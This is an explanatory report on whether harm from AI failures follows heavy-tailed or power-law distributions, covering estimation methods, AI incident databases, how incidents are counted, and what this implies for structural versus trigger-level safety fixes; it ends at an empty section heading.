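# Do AI failures follow heavy-tailed distributions, and would that favour structural fixes?

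## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now answer customers' questions, write software, screen job applicants and drive cars, and all of them sometimes fail. Most of these failures do little harm, as when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours or a coding assistant breaks a test, but a few do a great deal. Researchers who study accidents in power grids, computer networks and financial markets have long asked how much of the harm comes from the few large failures and how much from the many small ones, because the answer affects where to spend money on safety. Some writers on AI safety now ask the same question about AI.

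Suppose two companies each use an AI assistant to handle customers' bills. Each assistant fails 1,000 times in a year, costing its company about a million dollars. At the first company, every failure costs about $1,000. At the second, 999 failures cost about $100 each and one costs $900,000. Anyone who looked only at error rates, or only at the yearly loss, would think the two services were equally good.

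The first company can fix its errors in any order, since each tenth of the failures it removes saves about a tenth of the loss. If the second company removes 900 of its small failures, it saves 90,000 dollars, or 9%. It has to find out what caused the large one, because the loss figures would be the same in either of two cases. In the first, the assistant misread a refund rule, as it did on many other days, but this time a second program copied the mistake into every account overnight. Any of the other 999 failures might then have grown in the same way, and a limit on how many accounts the software may change before a person checks would have contained the large one. In the second case, the large failure came from a rare bug in currency conversion, unrelated to the other 999, and a patch would have prevented it.

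### Sizes, tails and exponents

The incident size, x, is the harm from one failure, measured in deaths, money lost, people affected or hours of outage. The total loss from n incidents is L = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The same incidents can be similar in size when measured in hours but very different when measured in money, because a two-hour outage may cost one customer nothing and another a day's sales.

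Some quantities stay close to a typical value, while others vary widely. Newman, in the physics review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, notes that the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. The usual dividing line between the two is the exponential distribution, in which each fixed increase in x cuts the chance of exceeding x by the same factor. A distribution has a heavy tail if P(X > x), the chance of an event larger than x, falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution. In symbols, e^(λx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive λ.

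A power law is a heavy tail with a particular shape:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x of at least m,

where m is the smallest size at which the law holds. The number α is the tail exponent, and it measures how steeply the chances fall: an incident above 10x is 10^α times rarer than one above x. At α = 1 that makes it ten times rarer, at α = 2 a hundred times. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail.

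When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Any real set of incidents still has a finite average, but Newman explains that the average from one sample is no guide to the average from the next, because an occasional enormous value outweighs the rest. His estimates for the intensity of wars and of solar flares both fall in this range.

Papers quote the exponent in two ways. Here α is always the tail exponent, which describes the chance of exceeding x. Many authors, including Newman, instead quote the exponent of the density, the curve that gives the relative frequency of each size, and that exponent is α plus 1. Under the "80/20 rule", for example, a fifth of the people hold four fifths of the wealth. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) correctly gives the tail exponent for this rule as 1.16, and *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) correctly gives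 the density exponent as 2.16. A reader who mistook 2.16 for the tail exponent would think the tail far lighter than it is.

The lognormal distribution is the power law's commonest rival. Its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, so that

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, μ is the average of ln x and s is its spread. The lognormal counts as heavy-tailed, but its mean is always finite, and far enough out it falls faster than any power law. In a small sample the two look much alike, and telling them apart takes formal tests. Nor are they the only candidates. Newman lists several very uneven quantities that do not follow a pure power law, including bird populations (probably lognormal) and the areas of American wildfires, which span six orders of magnitude and might fit a power law that an exponential cuts off at the top.

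### How much of the loss the largest failures cause

If incident sizes follow a power law with α above 1, a short calculation gives the share of the total loss that comes from the largest incidents. The fraction of incidents larger than x is p = (m/x)^α. Those incidents account for a fraction (m/x)^(α−1) of the loss. The first equation gives m/x = p^(1/α), and putting this into the second gives

share of total loss = p^(1−1/α).

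Newman derives the same result in terms of the density exponent. For the largest 1% of incidents (p = 0.01), the share is 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, at α = 1.2 and 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, at α = 1.5. The table adds other cases, with an exponential and a lognormal distribution for comparison.

| Distribution of sizes | Share of loss from largest 0.1% | From largest 1% | From largest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
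| Power law, α = 1.2 | 32% | 46% | 68% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 10% | 22% | 46% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| Lognormal, s = 2 | 14% | 37% | 76% |
| Exponential | 0.8% | 6% | 33% |

Heavy-tailed distributions vary widely in how much of the total loss comes from the largest incidents. A power law with α = 3 is heavy-tailed by definition, yet its largest 1% of incidents cause a slightly smaller share of the loss than the largest 1% under an exponential distribution. A lognormal with a wide spread concentrates the loss about as much as a power law with α between 1.2 and 1.5. An argument based on the concentration of harm therefore needs an estimate of that concentration, not just the name of the distribution.

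Any error in the assumed law also carries over to the formula. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that quantities computed from an assumed law may agree with the data much less well than the law itself does. Here, a small error in α changes the result substantially. Raising α from 1.2 to 1.5, for example, halves the top 1%'s share of the loss. The formula no longer applies when α is 1 or below. In that case, as the number of incidents grows, any fixed top fraction, however small, comes to account for nearly all of the loss.

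The largest of n incidents from a power law typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so more incidents tend to produce a larger maximum even if the systems haven't changed. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see "signs of thickening tails" in the rise of the worst cases from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. The lead author works for an AI insurance company. They also report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025. If incidents rose fourfold with it, then at α = 1.2 the largest would be about three times as big without any thickening of the tail. More incidents and a thicker tail may both be making the worst cases worse, but a rising maximum doesn't show how much each contributes.

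### Where a fix can act

A trigger is the event that starts a failure, such as a bug, a bad input or an operator's slip. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) studied 150 incidents in working systems that combine several AI components, and found a range of triggers. In 8% of the incidents, a language model made something up because the material it was given was full of irrelevant text. Another 6.7% involved timeouts that spread from one software tool to others, and 6% involved programs that retried a failed step forever or blocked each other from continuing.

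A trigger-level fix makes particular starting events rarer. For example, developers could retrain the language model on cluttered material so that it stops inventing answers when given such material, but this would not affect timeouts.

A structural fix limits how far any failure can spread, or how much is exposed to it, whatever the trigger. Suppose a bank runs all its AI services on one company's model. If it moves half of them to an unrelated model, a defect in either model can affect only half the services, and the bank does not need to know in advance what the defect will be. This kind of exposure is common. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a different structural fix for advanced AI. Because nobody can show that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely, it suggests designing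 groups of systems so that many would have to misbehave at once to cause an unacceptable outcome.

An absorbing measure helps the people affected cope with a failure, but doesn't make failures less frequent or less widespread. For example, a hospital that uses an AI tool to sort incoming patients can have nurses regularly practise sorting them by hand, so that patients still get seen when the tool fails.

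Safety engineers already use a similar division. In his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, describes a risk as the product of four factors: the probability that a hazard leads to an accident, its severity, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. He suggests dividing the result by their ability to cope. Trigger-level fixes act on the probability, structural fixes mostly on exposure and severity, and absorbing measures on vulnerability and the ability to cope. He offers the equation as a guide to thought, not as exact mathematics, and the three kinds of measure also overlap. For instance, a cap on retries is a trigger-level fix for an endless loop because it ends the loop, but it is also a structural fix because it keeps one stuck program from flooding the others with requests.

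### The argument, and who has made it

This report examines the following argument. AI failures are heavy-tailed, so a few large ones cause most of the harm. Heavy tails come from how a system's parts connect and how much depends on them, not from the trigger, because the same slip can cause a nuisance one day and a disaster another. Preventing triggers one at a time therefore leaves the large failures in place, so the people who build and deploy AI should change the system first.

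The second billing company shows where this could go wrong. Its losses were extremely concentrated, but in one of the two histories the remedy was still a patch. The final step also needs premises about what each kind of fix costs and achieves.

Hendrycks gives the fullest version of the argument in AI safety, but he makes its two halves separately and claims less than the full argument does. His discussion of accidents covers the half about fixes, using the example of an event planner whose guests keep spilling their drinks. The planner could ask the guests who spilled last time to be more careful, but a bigger room or a shorter guest list would work better, because crowding makes collisions likely whoever the guests are. Safety engineers call the place where the spill happens the "sharp end" of a system and background conditions such as crowding the "blunt end". Hendrycks argues that if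 one collision had not happened, another probably would have. He adds that some accidents have no faulty part to repair. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 after its leg sensors registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and the software shut off the engines, even though each component worked as its designers intended.

The drinks example supports acting on the system, but it doesn't involve heavy tails, because spills are all roughly the same size. A larger room helps by making spills rarer, and it would help just as much if no spill ever spread to a second guest.

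Later in the textbook, Hendrycks says that highly connected systems often produce heavy tails. He suggests asking whether one part can quickly affect many others and whether a single event can set off a cascade. If AI systems come to make many of society's decisions and interact with one another, he expects the answer to both questions to be yes. He bases this forecast on how such systems connect, not on a count of AI incidents. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a web page that accompanies the textbook, compares shark attacks with fires. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, but a fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may do most of the damage.

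His advice is also milder than "structure first". He argues that because rare, extreme events are dangerous, developers should be cautious about deploying AI on a large scale and should invest in safety before the evidence is complete. He recommends looser connections between parts and giving AI systems no more power than their tasks require, partly to limit exposure to extreme events. But he says that broad measures "may be more effective" and that narrowly targeted ones will also be needed. Earlier online writing on AI safety strategy used the same ideas from complex systems research and also recommended a mixture of broad and targeted measures.

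Later papers address separate parts of the question. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, argues that risk depends on a system's structure, that the best defence is a design in which the hazard never exists, and that AI research neglects safety at this level. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which random fluctuations near a critical threshold produce heavy-tailed damage. The model shows how such a tail could arise in AI systems, but does not show that one has arisen.

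Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, come closest to connecting the two halves of the question. They argue that small defects in a widely used model can spread to every setting that relies on it, and that interconnection makes AI prone to cascades and extreme events, while systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks. That last point would favour separation as a remedy, but their advice is more for regulators than for engineers: to act early and at scale, adapt the rules as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems.

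## How to test whether failures are heavy-tailed

Hendrycks and Perrier give reasons to expect heavy tails in AI failures, but neither measured them. Doing so requires a list of incident sizes and a method that can distinguish a power law from alternative distributions. Statisticians, physicists and insurers have developed such methods using data on cities, blackouts and insurance claims.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

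Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives

ln P(X > x) = α ln m − α ln x,

so a plot of ln P against ln x is a straight line with slope −α. Since Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s, researchers have plotted data on logarithmic axes, seen something roughly straight and read off the slope.

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three plots looked roughly straight on log-log axes. The usual measure of how well a line fits, r², is little help in identifying a power law, because lognormal data can also score highly on it.

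The slope can be badly wrong too. When they fitted a line to a histogram of 10,000 values with a true α of 1.5, they got 0.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. (The exponents here are 1 lower than theirs, because they quote density exponents.) That estimate implies an infinite mean, but the true mean was finite. Fitting a line to a plot of the probability of exceeding x gave a much closer estimate of 1.48, but its stated error was also unreliable, because neighbouring points on that curve count mostly the same values.

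### Fitting and testing a power law

Few real quantities follow a power law all the way down, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff, m, where the tail begins. Clauset and colleagues try each value in the data as m, discard everything smaller and fit a power law to the rest. They then compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

D = max |S(x) − F(x)|,

where S(x) is the share of the remaining incidents no larger than x, and F(x) is the share that the fitted law predicts. They keep the m that gives the smallest D.

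A cutoff that is too low lets in incidents that don't follow the law, which biases α, while one that is too high wastes data. In a deliberately difficult trial, locating the cutoff well took about 1,000 incidents above it. The cutoff can also change a test's conclusion, as Bhati, Ebner and Khandelwal (2026) found in *Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization* when they applied a new test to Danish fire-insurance losses.

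For a given cutoff, the maximum-likelihood estimate of α is the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. With n incidents above m, it is

α̂ = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)].

The Hill estimator, α̂, is 1 divided by the average of ln(x/m), where x is the size of an incident above the cutoff m. The further incidents reach above the cutoff, the smaller α̂ becomes. With n incidents, its standard error is roughly α̂/√n, or 14% of the estimate with 50 incidents and 10% with 100. Clauset and colleagues treat 50 as the minimum for a usable estimate.

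The formula gives an α for any data, so the analyst must also check the fit. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets, drawing values above m from the fitted power law and values below m from the real data. Each set is then fitted from scratch, with its own cutoff, α and D. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real one.

A small p-value in this test is evidence against the power law, because data from a true power law would rarely fit so badly. In most published studies, by contrast, a small p-value supports the author's hypothesis. Clauset and colleagues rule out the power law when the p-value is 0.1 or below. A large p-value doesn't prove a power law, because lognormal and exponential samples of 100 values or fewer also typically passed the test in their trials.

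The last step is therefore to compare the power law with its rivals. If f₁ is the density of the fitted power law and f₂ that of the best-fitting rival, the log-likelihood ratio is

R = Σ [ln f₁(xᵢ) − ln f₂(xᵢ)].

A positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the rival. This comparison has its own p-value, and here a small one means that the sign of R, positive or negative, is probably not due to chance. The truncated power law, a rival whose density is a power law multiplied by e^(−λx), needs separate treatment. Setting λ to zero gives back the pure power law, so the truncated version never fits worse, and the analyst has to check whether it fits better by more than chance would produce.

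Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to 24 data sets that earlier researchers had thought might follow power laws. They found the power law truly convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. Seven data sets failed the simulation test. The lognormal could be ruled out only for the sizes of web downloads, and for almost a dozen data sets the truncated power law fit clearly better than the pure one. For US blackouts, with 59 tail events, they couldn't firmly rule out even an exponential.

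### Ten losses by hand

Suppose a company's AI systems cause ten losses above a cutoff of $10,000 in one year. The table gives them in thousands of dollars.

| Loss, x | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 95 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(x/10) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.57 | 2.25 | 4.25 |

The unrounded logarithms add up to 11.83, so α̂ = 10/11.83 = 0.85, with a standard error of 0.85/√10 = 0.27. The widest gap between the data and the fitted law is at 19, where the law predicts that 42% of losses are that size or smaller and the actual share is 50%, so D is 0.08. With only ten losses, even a fit this close is weak evidence for the law.

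Without the largest loss, the estimate of α becomes 9/7.58 = 1.19, with a standard error of 0.40. Removing that one incident moves the estimate from below 1, where the mean is infinite, to above 1, where it is finite. If the company had settled the case quietly and left it out of its records, an analyst would have reached a different conclusion about the tail. Both estimates have margins of error too wide to establish whether the mean is finite.

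### When averages stop working

A power law has infinite variance if α is 2 or below, even if its mean is finite. With finite variance, the error in a sample average eventually shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many incidents. When α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks only as n^(1/α − 1), so halving it takes 8 times as many incidents at α = 1.5 and 64 times as many at α = 1.2. When α is 1 or below, the sample average doesn't converge, however many incidents are collected.

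A finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable average in samples of ordinary size. Taleb (2018) calculates in *How Much Data Do You Need?* that at α = 3, an average needs 543 observations to be as stable as one from 30 observations drawn from a bell curve. At an α of about 1.14, it needs more than a billion.

This makes yearly trends unreliable. Suppose the company has the nine smaller losses in one year, and the same nine plus the $700,000 loss in the next. Its average loss rises from about $30,000 to $97,000, even if its systems haven't changed. The median rises only from $19,000 to $21,500. If the following year has no large loss, the average falls again, and the company may mistakenly attribute the fall to a safeguard it has just bought.

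Electricity companies face the same problem but have far more data. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) analysed records from five US utilities, each with between 2,706 and 7,000 outage events over 6 to 17 years. They estimated costs from the hours customers spent without power. Using the costliest 10% of events at four utilities and 5% at the other, they found α values of 0.73, 0.75, 0.83, 1.00 and 1.47. They think the utility with an α of 1.47 has a lighter tail because it serves a mainly urban area.

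They propose replacing the average cost with the Average Log Event Cost, which is the mean of log₁₀(cost) over the large events. The logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential distribution, so its average settles quickly as events accumulate. At the utility with α = 0.75, large events cost at least $2.40 per customer served, and the worst cost $3,523. The average logarithm was 0.96, or about $9, with a standard error of about 3%.

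To calculate the error in the ordinary average, Ahmad and Dobson assumed that no blackout could exceed a month without power for every customer. This makes the mean finite whatever α is. Even so, the standard error at the same utility was 105% of the mean if the tail followed a power law up to that limit, and 65% if it followed a lognormal. The ordinary average is therefore nearly useless there under either distribution. Ahmad and Dobson's follow-up, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026), counts the lines that failed in each event. It estimates that an index based on logarithms needs about 199 large events for 10% accuracy, while one without logarithms needs 1,090.

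The metric is this stable because logarithms give the largest events less weight. The utility with α = 0.75 had 384 large events, so if its worst blackout had cost ten times as much, the metric would have risen by only 1/384, or 0.003. The metric is therefore good for tracking whether the tail is changing, but a poor guide to how much money to set aside.

### How records distort the tail

Incident records are rarely a fair sample. A sharp reporting threshold doesn't bias the estimate of α if it lies below m, because the part of a power law above any threshold is a power law with the same α. Suppose instead that the chance of being recorded rises gradually, so that a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, as may well happen with AI incidents that databases collect from the news. Over the range where this holds, it lowers the measured exponent by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, so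 a true α of 1.3 looks like 1.0 and the tail looks heavier than it is.

A record can also miss part of each incident. In *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024) simulated records that capture each unit of an event, such as each person affected, with the same probability. Data from true power laws then often failed the tests of Clauset and colleagues, because partial observation distorts the lower end of the distribution and the procedure tended to set the cutoff too low to exclude the distortion.

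Insurers often don't know a loss's final size for years. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, note that some claims arrive late and others take decades to settle, so the amount paid so far is only a lower bound. Treating that amount as final will make the tail look lighter than it is, especially for recent years.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as one incident. Ahmad and Dobson group outages that overlap in time, because a single storm can bring down hundreds of lines. Such choices affect α. If the five smallest of the ten losses above were one fault that staff had logged five times, merging them into a single loss of 72 would lower the estimate from 0.85 to 0.50. Pooling incidents with different causes can also mislead. In their follow-up, Ahmad and Dobson found an α of 1.3 overall, but 0.5 for events mainly due to weather (only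 29 of them), 1.03 for trees and 2.51 for everything else.

Rounding matters most when the cutoff m is only a few units. Clauset and colleagues generated whole numbers from 1 upwards with a true α of 1.5, and the Hill estimator gave 3.46 when they treated the numbers as continuous. Replacing m with m − ½ in the formula removes most of the error if the cutoff is at least about 6 units.

Losses also have an upper limit, such as the ceiling on an insurance policy or the number of customers a service has. Near that limit the tail drops below the straight line. Albrecher and Beirlant found that the line for annual German flood losses from 1980 to 2013 bends at the 15 largest values, and they estimated the limit at 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. The tail may also thin out gradually, for example because insurers inspect their largest claims more closely. *Probability Distributions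 in Complex Systems* (2007) warns that an exponential cutoff of this kind distorts the estimated exponent. It gives the rule of thumb that a power law is meaningful only if it holds over at least two to three powers of ten.

### How many incidents it takes

A lognormal with a wide spread, s, can pass even that check. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009) show in *Gibrat's law for cities* that a lognormal's apparent exponent rises by ln λ/(2s²) as sizes increase by a factor of λ. With s = 3.4, the exponent rises by only 0.3 over a thousandfold range, which would be hard to see on a plot. With s = 1.25, it rises by 1.5 over a hundredfold range.

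The economists Eeckhout and Levy drew opposite conclusions from the same census of US cities. A later paper attributed their disagreement to weak tests and used the most powerful unbiased one, which divides the standard deviation of ln(x/m) by its mean, where x is a city's population and m is the smallest population included. For a power law, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution, so the true ratio is 1. For a lognormal, the ratio is lower because the logarithms come from the upper end of a bell curve, which falls off faster than an exponential. The test rejects the power law if the ratio is too far below 1. The paper found that the 1,000 or so largest cities follow a power law with α of about 1.4, while a lognormal describes the smaller ones better.

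The same ratio can be used to estimate how many incidents an analyst needs. Suppose incident sizes are lognormal, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of rejecting the power law at the 5% significance level. If the tail is the largest tenth of incidents, the ratio is 0.87, and a normal approximation gives about 300 tail events, or 3,000 incidents. If the tail is the largest hundredth, the ratio is 0.92, and the analyst needs about 800 tail events, or 80,000 incidents. The spread of the lognormal doesn't affect these estimates, because it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithms by the same factor.

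These figures assume a complete record and a known cutoff, so a real study probably needs closer to 1,000 tail events, and even that may not be enough. Sormunen and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a lognormal with s = 2, and some of the partial records they took from those values still met strict criteria for a power law. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) adds that a power law is a limiting case of a truncated lognormal, so no test can reject every lognormal. The result can also switch back and forth as the analyst moves the cutoff.

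Whether it matters if the tail is lognormal or power-law depends on the question. Within the range of the data, the two distributions can give very similar estimates of how much of the loss comes from the largest incidents, but they diverge beyond it. For example, if a power law matches a lognormal with s = 2 at the sizes exceeded by one incident in 10 and one in 1,000, it makes an incident at least a hundred times larger than the second size about 80 times as likely as the lognormal does. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a network engineer planning capacity may only need to know that the tail is heavy, but a researcher inferring the mechanism behind it may need to know its exact form.

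## What the records of AI incidents can show

Nobody appears to have published a fit of any distribution to the harm that AI incidents cause. The closest result is a power law for the number of news reports about each incident. Public records now list thousands of incidents, but very few entries include the size of the harm, which the tests described above require.

### The three main records

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or an existing one. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from that database and uses a language model to rate each one's severity in 13 categories of harm, based on the reports. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects events automatically from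 the news, including "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet.

| Record | How an event gets in | Latest count | Measure of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors choose from submissions and their own research | Numbered up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | No severity field |
| MIT tracker | Copied from the AI Incident Database | 1,498 in June 2026 | Levels 0 to 5 for each kind of harm |
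| OECD monitor | Software selects from news articles | About 18,434 incidents and hazards in October 2026 | Types of harm only |

The criteria for entry are broad. A recent entry in the AI Incident Database describes a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. The OECD's monitor lists a North Korean torpedo test as a hazard, and a wave of cyberattacks in Japan as an incident even though the use of AI was only suspected. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that each repository defines an incident differently. The choice of record also greatly affects how many incidents are found. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from the AIAAIC collection and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

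The editors' interests also affect which incidents they add. Between May and July 2026 they added 148, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), reports of fake election videos there prompted a search through older local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, add that a count of incidents combines how often a system fails per use, how much people use it, and how likely a failure is to reach the news. They also say that the AI Incident Database under-represents minor events. This makes a tail look heavier than it is, as the previous section showed. They found only 75 self-driving car incidents in the database over almost 11 years, with none in 57% of the months.

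Many of the incidents aren't failures in the ordinary sense. MIT classifies about half of them as intentional, and deepfake video generators are the most common type of AI system involved. In the June 2026 data, 567 of the 1,498 incidents fall under "malicious actors" and 314 under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. If the tail is the largest tenth of those 314, it contains 31 incidents, fewer than the 50 that Clauset and colleagues treat as the minimum for estimating α.

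### Why severity levels cannot give α

The MIT tracker comes closest to measuring the size of incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of the tracker's classification tool, which had ten categories of harm. A language model summarised each incident and listed the harms, then rated the severity of each harm in a separate step, without access to the original commentary, which had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

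*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the June 2026 data. Level 1 means negligible harm, and levels 4 and 5 are "severe or catastrophic". For direct financial loss, the paper reports 1,166 incidents at level 1 and ten at level 5, which leaves 322 at levels 0, 2, 3 and 4 combined.

This looks like a distribution with many small losses and a few large ones, but the levels only put incidents in order. To get from levels to α, an analyst would need to know the dollar amount at which each level starts. If N₂ incidents reach level 2 and N₅ reach level 5, and those levels start at t₂ and t₅ dollars, then a power law between them has

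α = ln(N₂/N₅) / ln(t₅/t₂).

Here N₅ is 10 and N₂ is at most 332. α is then at most 1.7 if each level starts at twice the amount of the one below, at most 1.1 if it starts at three times, and at most 0.5 if it starts at ten times. The ratings are therefore compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean.

Publishing the thresholds in dollars would help only partly. Level 5 has no upper limit, so a loss far above its threshold gets the same rating as one just over it, and these losses matter most for the tail. Only ten incidents are rated level 5, so a few wrong ratings would also change the result. An analyst also cannot add up ratings across kinds of harm, because Mylius does not claim that a level 3 in one category equals a level 3 in another.

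Giudici and colleagues calculate an index of concentration, which doesn't treat the levels as amounts, and find that environmental harm has the highest value. The index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over levels 1 to 5, using separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm scores 0.461, just below the 0.462 it would score if every incident were at a single level. The value is high because almost all the incidents did negligible environmental damage. In an earlier version of the tracker, MIT found only one incident with a direct environmental score above 1. The high value therefore doesn't show that a few incidents caused most of the environmental damage, and Giudici and colleagues caution that it doesn't imply more severe harm.

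Dollar losses would solve the problem of scale, but the databases seldom record them. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found no severity field in the databases it compared and proposed adding one. The field would be hard to fill in because editors work mainly from news stories, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about the extent of harm is unavoidable. Companies also have little reason to publish their losses, and a wrongful arrest or a fake nude image of a pupil has no obvious dollar value.

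Among the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, at least seven have a sum of money in the title. The sums range from about $2,000, which a man in Indore lost to a voice-cloning scam, to $75 million in proceeds for a group of scam networks. In all seven, someone used or manipulated AI to take money. Even a distribution that fit these amounts well would describe fraud, and would be weak evidence about bugs in billing software.

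### A power law in news coverage

The only published power law is in *RiskNet*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026). They used software to find 264,776 news reports about specific AI incidents, mostly in English and Chinese, and to group them into 54,386 incidents. The average incident had 4.87 reports, and about 30% had only one. On logarithmic axes, the upper part of the distribution of reports per incident looked roughly straight, and they fitted an exponent of 2.53. The tail exponent is 2.53 if that figure describes the chance that an incident has more than x reports, or 1.53 if it describes the density.

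The number of articles about an AI incident measures how much attention it received. A deepfake of a head of state may get hundreds of articles and do little damage, while a faulty benefits system may harm thousands of people before any journalist notices. To infer from the distribution of coverage whether harm is heavy-tailed, one would have to know how coverage grows with harm, and nobody has measured that for AI.

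The power law is also doubtful as a description of coverage. Zhang and colleagues call the tail truncated, and the largest incident has only 151 reports. About 1,900 incidents have more than 20 reports. If a power law held above that point, the largest incident would typically have around 400 reports at α = 2.53, or 2,800 at α = 1.53. The method may have caused this ceiling, because 151 is one report plus 150 others, and the program, to save computing time, compared each report only with the 150 whose text was most similar and the 150 whose extracted details were most similar.

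The way the program merged reports had an even larger effect. An early trial used a loose rule: if report A matched B and B matched C, all three belonged to the same incident. This put more than 260,000 reports, about 98% of the total, into one incident. The final rule requires every report in an incident to match every other, and with the same reports, the largest incident had 151 reports. This rule tends to split incidents up, since it produced 476 incidents from a test set of 351 known ones.

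### What counts as one incident

Human editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In early 2026, editors of the AI Incident Database added a series of similar deepfake adverts for health products as separate incidents, one for each group of people impersonated. Yet an investment scam that used 15,500 web domains is one incident, and so is a Taiwanese romance scam in which a ring allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The database also has a category for "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as events with similar causes, harms and systems to an earlier incident. If small repeats are recorded as variants while large ones are recorded as new incidents, the list of incidents will undercount small events.

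The Taiwanese case shows how much this matters. The ring allegedly took at least $28.3 million, or about $1,400 per victim. A hypothetical record might contain this scam and 999 others, each with a single victim who lost $14,000, the amount a woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost to a deepfake of the YouTuber MrBeast.

| Counting rule | Number of incidents | Largest 0.1% of incidents | Their share of the loss |
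|---|---|---|---|
| One incident per scam operation | 1,000 | The Taiwanese ring | 67% |
| One incident per victim | 20,999 | 21 people who lost $14,000 each | 0.7% |

The losses are extremely concentrated under the first rule and not concentrated at all under the second. An insurer that pays each victim separately may prefer the second rule, but the first is more useful for deciding between trigger-level and structural fixes because it groups losses that have a common source.

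A fault in driver-assistance software that contributes to 300 crashes raises the same problem, because it could count as one incident or 300. Editors can group crashes by fault only if they know the fault, and investigators may take years to find it. Until then, editors group crashes by what the news stories have in common. Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed motorway construction zones in Arizona and California share one entry in the database. Two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart have separate entries because they belonged to different companies. Automatic grouping is no more consistent. On 16 October 2026, the OECD's monitor had two entries covering the same G7 plan to rehearse AI cyberattacks.

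Sometimes the question is whether an event belongs in the record at all. On 28 February 2026 a deadly US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Atherton lists it as Incident 1492, but describes the targeting system only as "purportedly AI-enabled" and "reportedly implicated". (Incident 1493 is about chatbots that wrongly told users a photograph of the victims' graveyard came from an unrelated disaster.)

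A single uncertain case like this can determine how heavy the tail appears. Suppose a record holds 50 fatal incidents of one death each, and AI may have played a part in another event that killed 100 people. Adding that event would raise the largest incident's share of all deaths from 2% to 67%. An analyst who left it out because AI's role was unproven would therefore find a thin tail instead of a very heavy one.

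One way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice is to count only the harm that AI added. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss that would have occurred without it. If officers would have picked the same target without the system, the AI incident at Minab has a size of zero. If they would have spared the school, the incident's size is the total number of deaths in the strike. The definition is sensible, but it requires people to estimate the loss AI added instead of just counting the deaths.

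### What insurers know so far

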